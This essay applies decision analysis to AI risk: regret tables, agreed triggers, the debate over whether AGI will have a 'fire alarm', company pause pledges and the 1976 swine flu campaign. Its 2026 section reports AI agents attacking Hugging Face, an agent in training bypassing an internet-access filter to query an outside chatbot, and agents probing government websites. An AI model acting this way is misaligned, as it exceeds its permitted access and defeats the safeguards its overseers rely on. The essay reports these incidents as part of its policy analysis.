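Convergence Analysis illustrates scenario planning for AI by combining three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. It recommends looking at the combinations because a planner who would normally prefer AGI to arrive late might want it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy.

The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 features of the future, with 47 possible values between them, which could combine in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts what they expected and grouping the answers, but this brought back the experts' sense of what was plausible.

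*Robust decision making* uses computers to avoid narrowing the range of futures too early. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed plan through a large number of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. People wait until the end to discuss how likely the remaining bad conditions are, when they can see which ones affect the decision.

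Analysts often compare plans by their *regret*, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best available plan would have cost there. In the blackout example, the council might also consider a full backup system, which costs £60 million and prevents 90% of the loss. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including damage, in millions of pounds:

| Plan | Cost without a blackout | Cost with a blackout | Regret without | Regret with |
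|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 | 390 |
| Generators | 1 | 301 | 1 | 191 |
| Full backup | 60 | 110 | 60 | 0 |

One simple rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the full backup, with a largest regret of 60. But this rule ignores probability, so following it would mean spending £60 million even if such a blackout happened only once in a million years.

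It is more useful to work out the range of probabilities over which each plan is cheapest on average. Doing nothing is cheapest below 0.5%, the generators from 0.5% to about 24%, and the full backup above that. An engineer who puts the chance of a blackout at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 20% can therefore both vote for the generators without settling their disagreement about how likely a blackout is.

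The method works only if the simulation includes the futures that matter. A computer can vary the length of a blackout thousands of times, but it won't add a consequence that nobody programmed, such as a city running out of clean water because the treatment plant has no power.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, looks for AI policies that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Its examples include technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon. But even the policies meant to suit both dates work only if there is time to carry them out, and the report acknowledges that many of its recommended preparations will not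 be ready if AGI arrives within a few years.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Planners can also agree now on what would make them act later. The council might decide to buy the generators if the grid's spare capacity fell below 5%. Its members would then argue about what counts as a serious warning before anyone had a reason to play it down.

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If generators take eighteen months to install, a storm forecast two weeks ahead comes too late to order them. The RAND report makes the same point about jobs. Governments can wait for evidence that AI is putting people out of work before they expand support, but retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start building them before that evidence appears.

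The report suggests that if AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away. But it warns against letting such signs automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and none of these events on its own changed policy dramatically.

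### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that there will never be a clear sign that AGI is near. He starts from the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students in groups often failed to report smoke that students alone usually reported. In his view, a fire alarm gets people out mainly by creating *common knowledge*: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because so many alarms are false.

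Yudkowsky expects that people will always be able to argue about what the signs of AGI mean, as they can about smoke. One reason is that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

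Yudkowsky chose these two examples because the experts were wrong, so the examples don't show how often experts make this mistake. He argues that people who don't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

A reader's comment on the essay shows that this can happen without anyone making a mistake. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls on average before every roll, including the last. Someone who planned to act when that estimate fell to five would never act, although the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is always about 23%. Similarly, if AGI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year, rational forecasters can see no change in their estimates of the time remaining just before it arrives.

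Another reason is that an impressive result can show that a task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play superb chess with methods useless for most other things. A sceptic can argue that the next achievement is just as narrow, and will sometimes be right.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. That prediction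 seems to have narrowly held, since programs reached about 90% in 2019. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that confident claims about the distant future were not based on a worked-out forecast.

He suggests a way to check whether your hesitation comes from doubt about the danger or from fear of looking foolish. You imagine that you still give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but that everyone else agrees and approves of acting on it. If acting would then feel much easier, your hesitation was not mainly about the date.

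### Alarms that people build

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, accepts that fear of embarrassment may make people too cautious about showing concern, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) points out that actual fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. One explanation is that some customers wanted to finish their meals, but she isn't sure how well the evidence supports it.

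She thinks groups usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering seems to have grown this way, starting with a few worried people and without any single event that convinced everybody. If she is right, people who have seen no alarm for AI should follow the evidence as it comes in, and allow for the chance that those around them are hiding their worry, rather than conclude that they must act at once.

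Grace also questions whether the groups in such experiments are biased. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means danger have more evidence between them than one person does, and someone alone might be too easily alarmed. Her doubt is fair in general, but it applies less well to the smoke experiment, where the students hid their uncertainty from each other by looking calm.

Grace's most useful observation for planners is that people build fire alarms. An alarm gets students out of a dormitory largely because the university decided long ago that everyone must leave when it rings. The official who wrote that rule did so when there was no fire and risked no embarrassment, and students can follow it without admitting that they are afraid. Grace suggests that institutions could likewise write cautious rules for AI well before any emergency. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the related point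 that people respond to alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 tested part of the disagreement. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Yudkowsky was wrong in at least one important respect. It argues that using ChatGPT gave many people who hadn't followed AI a direct sense of where it was heading, and that this made policies against its risks much easier to propose. One comment on the essay describes a general tendency, "sleepwalk bias", to underestimate how much people will react to a danger once they notice it. The essay's own example is COVID-19, when many people avoided restaurants without waiting for a lockdown.

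The essay also expresses regret about missed preparation. It argues that if people worried about AI had foreseen that companies would release early general-purpose AI widely for profit, they could have started earlier on a system in which failed safety tests would trigger an industry-wide slowdown.

Later events look more like Grace's gradual escalation than the unchanging uncertainty Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that strong signs would not produce agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Within days, Axios reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI.

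### Not waiting for a feeling you can predict

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another reason not to wait in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that seeing what new language models could do made the danger feel more real to him, even though his considered views had long allowed for such progress. He argues that if you can predict that you will be more worried once you see advanced AI up close, you should be more worried now.

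The argument rests on a rule of probability. Your present estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of a frightening demonstration in the next five years that would raise your estimate of catastrophe to 10%, and that otherwise your estimate will fall to 1%. It should now be

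0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

Someone who puts the probability of a disaster at 1% today cannot consistently expect that estimate to rise to 10% in half of all futures and never fall below 1% in the others. By the same rule, they should think there is at most a 2% chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 50% or more.

However, the rule covers only changes you expect to be reasonable responses to evidence. A homeowner may know he will want insurance after a flood because the memory will be vivid. If the flood would teach him nothing new about the river, his future fear gives him no reason to think now that a flood is more likely. Likewise, someone who predicts that a dramatic AI incident will frighten her should ask whether the incident would be good evidence or just easy to remember. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for people whose considered views already allow for the danger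 but whose feelings do not yet match those views.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

AI companies have tried to build alarms of the kind Grace describes. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The company chose this response before any model had reached the capability that would trigger it.

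Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous systems from people who take less care. But AI companies are usually close rivals, so a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead may rarely apply. The change also shows a weakness in any warning system that a company sets for itself, since the company can also remove it.

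Anthropic still paused some of its work after removing the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 2026, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't learn that they were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An agreed trigger for pausing would not have helped that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew it had been met.

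On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September the company also applied a threshold it had set in advance, classing its GPT-6 Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It said it would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

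A broader pause followed later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

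These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes stop for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that they have working alarms. News agencies disagreed about what had set off the September pause, and OpenAI's condition for ending it depends on the company's own confidence. An agreed alarm would have a defined trigger, someone responsible for checking for it and conditions for restarting work, all set in advance. Ideally, it would also apply to competitors, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge.

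### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a loss is large enough, the threshold formula seems to justify preparing for almost anything. If the cost stays at £1 million and the share prevented at 40%, but the loss rises to £500 trillion, the threshold falls to one in 200 million. Nobody can tell a danger with that probability from one a thousand times less likely, so anyone with a sufficiently terrible story could claim the money. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward or threatens a harm just as large.

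The RAND report acknowledges that planners could defend any extra safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. It adds that precautions have drawbacks that are hard to see. Rules for AI may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research whose benefits nobody will ever be able to measure.

One reply is that the main dispute about AI involves larger probabilities than these. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the experts put it higher. Societies often insure against risks in that range. This reply is only as sound as those estimates, and forecasts of extinction change so much with the wording of the question that they are weak evidence by themselves.

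A better reply is to examine r. To justify spending, a planner has to show that a particular measure would prevent part of the loss, not just that the loss would be huge. A mugger's victim has no reason to think that handing over his wallet is more likely to prevent disaster than to cause it, but the council can explain how a generator keeps a hospital running. Many proposals about AI fall between these cases. Better security at AI companies makes models harder to steal, but the effect of slowing one company depends on what its rivals do, so r could even be negative.

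Planners also have limited budgets, so they can rank measures by how much loss each pound would prevent. They still have to deal with tiny probabilities, but they then compare spending on a vague danger with spending on floods, epidemics and blackouts, which people know much more about.

### False alarms and the swine flu campaign

A planner who follows the threshold formula will often prepare for things that don't happen. With a threshold of 0.5%, a council that prepares for a danger just above it will see no disaster about 199 times in 200. Each of these occasions may look like a false alarm and cost the council some trust. If a false alarm does damage worth D, the threshold becomes

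(C + D) / (rL + D)

With D = 3 and the earlier figures, this is 4/203, or about 2%. A loss of trust worth £3 million therefore raises the threshold fourfold.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms do harm of this kind. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The simplest explanation is that people there had stopped taking shelter, though the comparison can't prove it.

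A well-known false alarm in American public health began in early 1976, when a new flu virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The virus resembled one found in pigs, and scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. The memory of 1918 strongly influenced the response. In a memo, the head of the Center for Disease Control described a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic but gave no numerical probability. In March, President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country.

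The epidemic never came. The vaccination campaign began in October and stopped in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in total.

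The outcome alone doesn't show that preparing was a mistake. The government set aside about $135 million. Suppose an epidemic would have killed 100,000 people, vaccination would have saved half of them, and we value each life at only $100,000. The benefit would then be $5 billion, so vaccination was worth its cost if the chance of an epidemic was above 2.7%. An official who remembered 1918 could reasonably have thought in March that the chance was higher than that.

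In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for being too confident in theories that rested on little evidence, and for deciding more than they had to at the time. Manufacturers needed to start making the vaccine in the spring, but nobody had to decide then to inject everyone in the autumn. Officials also set no point at which they would reconsider. By October, winter had passed in the southern hemisphere without the virus appearing there, which should have lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and supported the campaign in March, by then favoured storing the vaccine until it was needed.

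David Sencer, who had written the memo, defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), written with his colleague J. Donald Millar. They argued that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, and that flu could have spread across the country before clinics had time to use a stockpile. The second argument is more important, because a trigger is useful only if people can respond in time. Even without agreeing on how likely an epidemic was, officials could have estimated in March how many weeks the injections would take and compared that with how fast earlier epidemics had spread.
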